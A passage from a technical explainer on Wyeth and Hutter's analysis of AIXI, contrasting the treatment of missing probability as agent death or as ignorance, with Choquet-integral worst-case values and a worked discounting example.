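| The agent dies, with a utility of 0 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.0 |
| Worst case over the credal set | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 |
| Rescale the probabilities to sum to 1 | 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 2 = 5.0 |

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the worst case in general with the *Choquet integral*, a form of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to one. They prove that it gives AIXI's usual value function if rewards are never negative and can be zero. In the worst continuation after a program stops, the agent receives zero reward forever, which is also how the standard formula treats death. Standard AIXI therefore already acts as if it were planning for the worst case over a credal set.

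The two interpretations can recommend different actions when the lowest possible reward isn't zero. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward of 1 in each round, or try for a reward of 2 with a 50 per cent chance that the interaction ends first. Rewards have a weight of 1/2 in the first round, and the weight halves each round after that. Always taking 1 is worth 1 in total. Always trying for 2 is worth 2/3 if the end means death, so the agent takes 1. But if the missing probability represents ignorance about rewards that are always 1 or 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 in every round. Always trying for 2 is then worth 4/3 under the pessimistic rule, so the agent takes the risk.

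Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to an agent's chance of dying. They also find that, for some utility functions, a program can approach the worst-case values from below but can't do the same under the death interpretation. But they acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify preparing for the worst, and suggest that a principled way of rescaling might be better. Their credal set comes from the same class of programs as before. It leaves open how a program that stopped printing would have continued, but the programs' weights still determine how much probability is left open.
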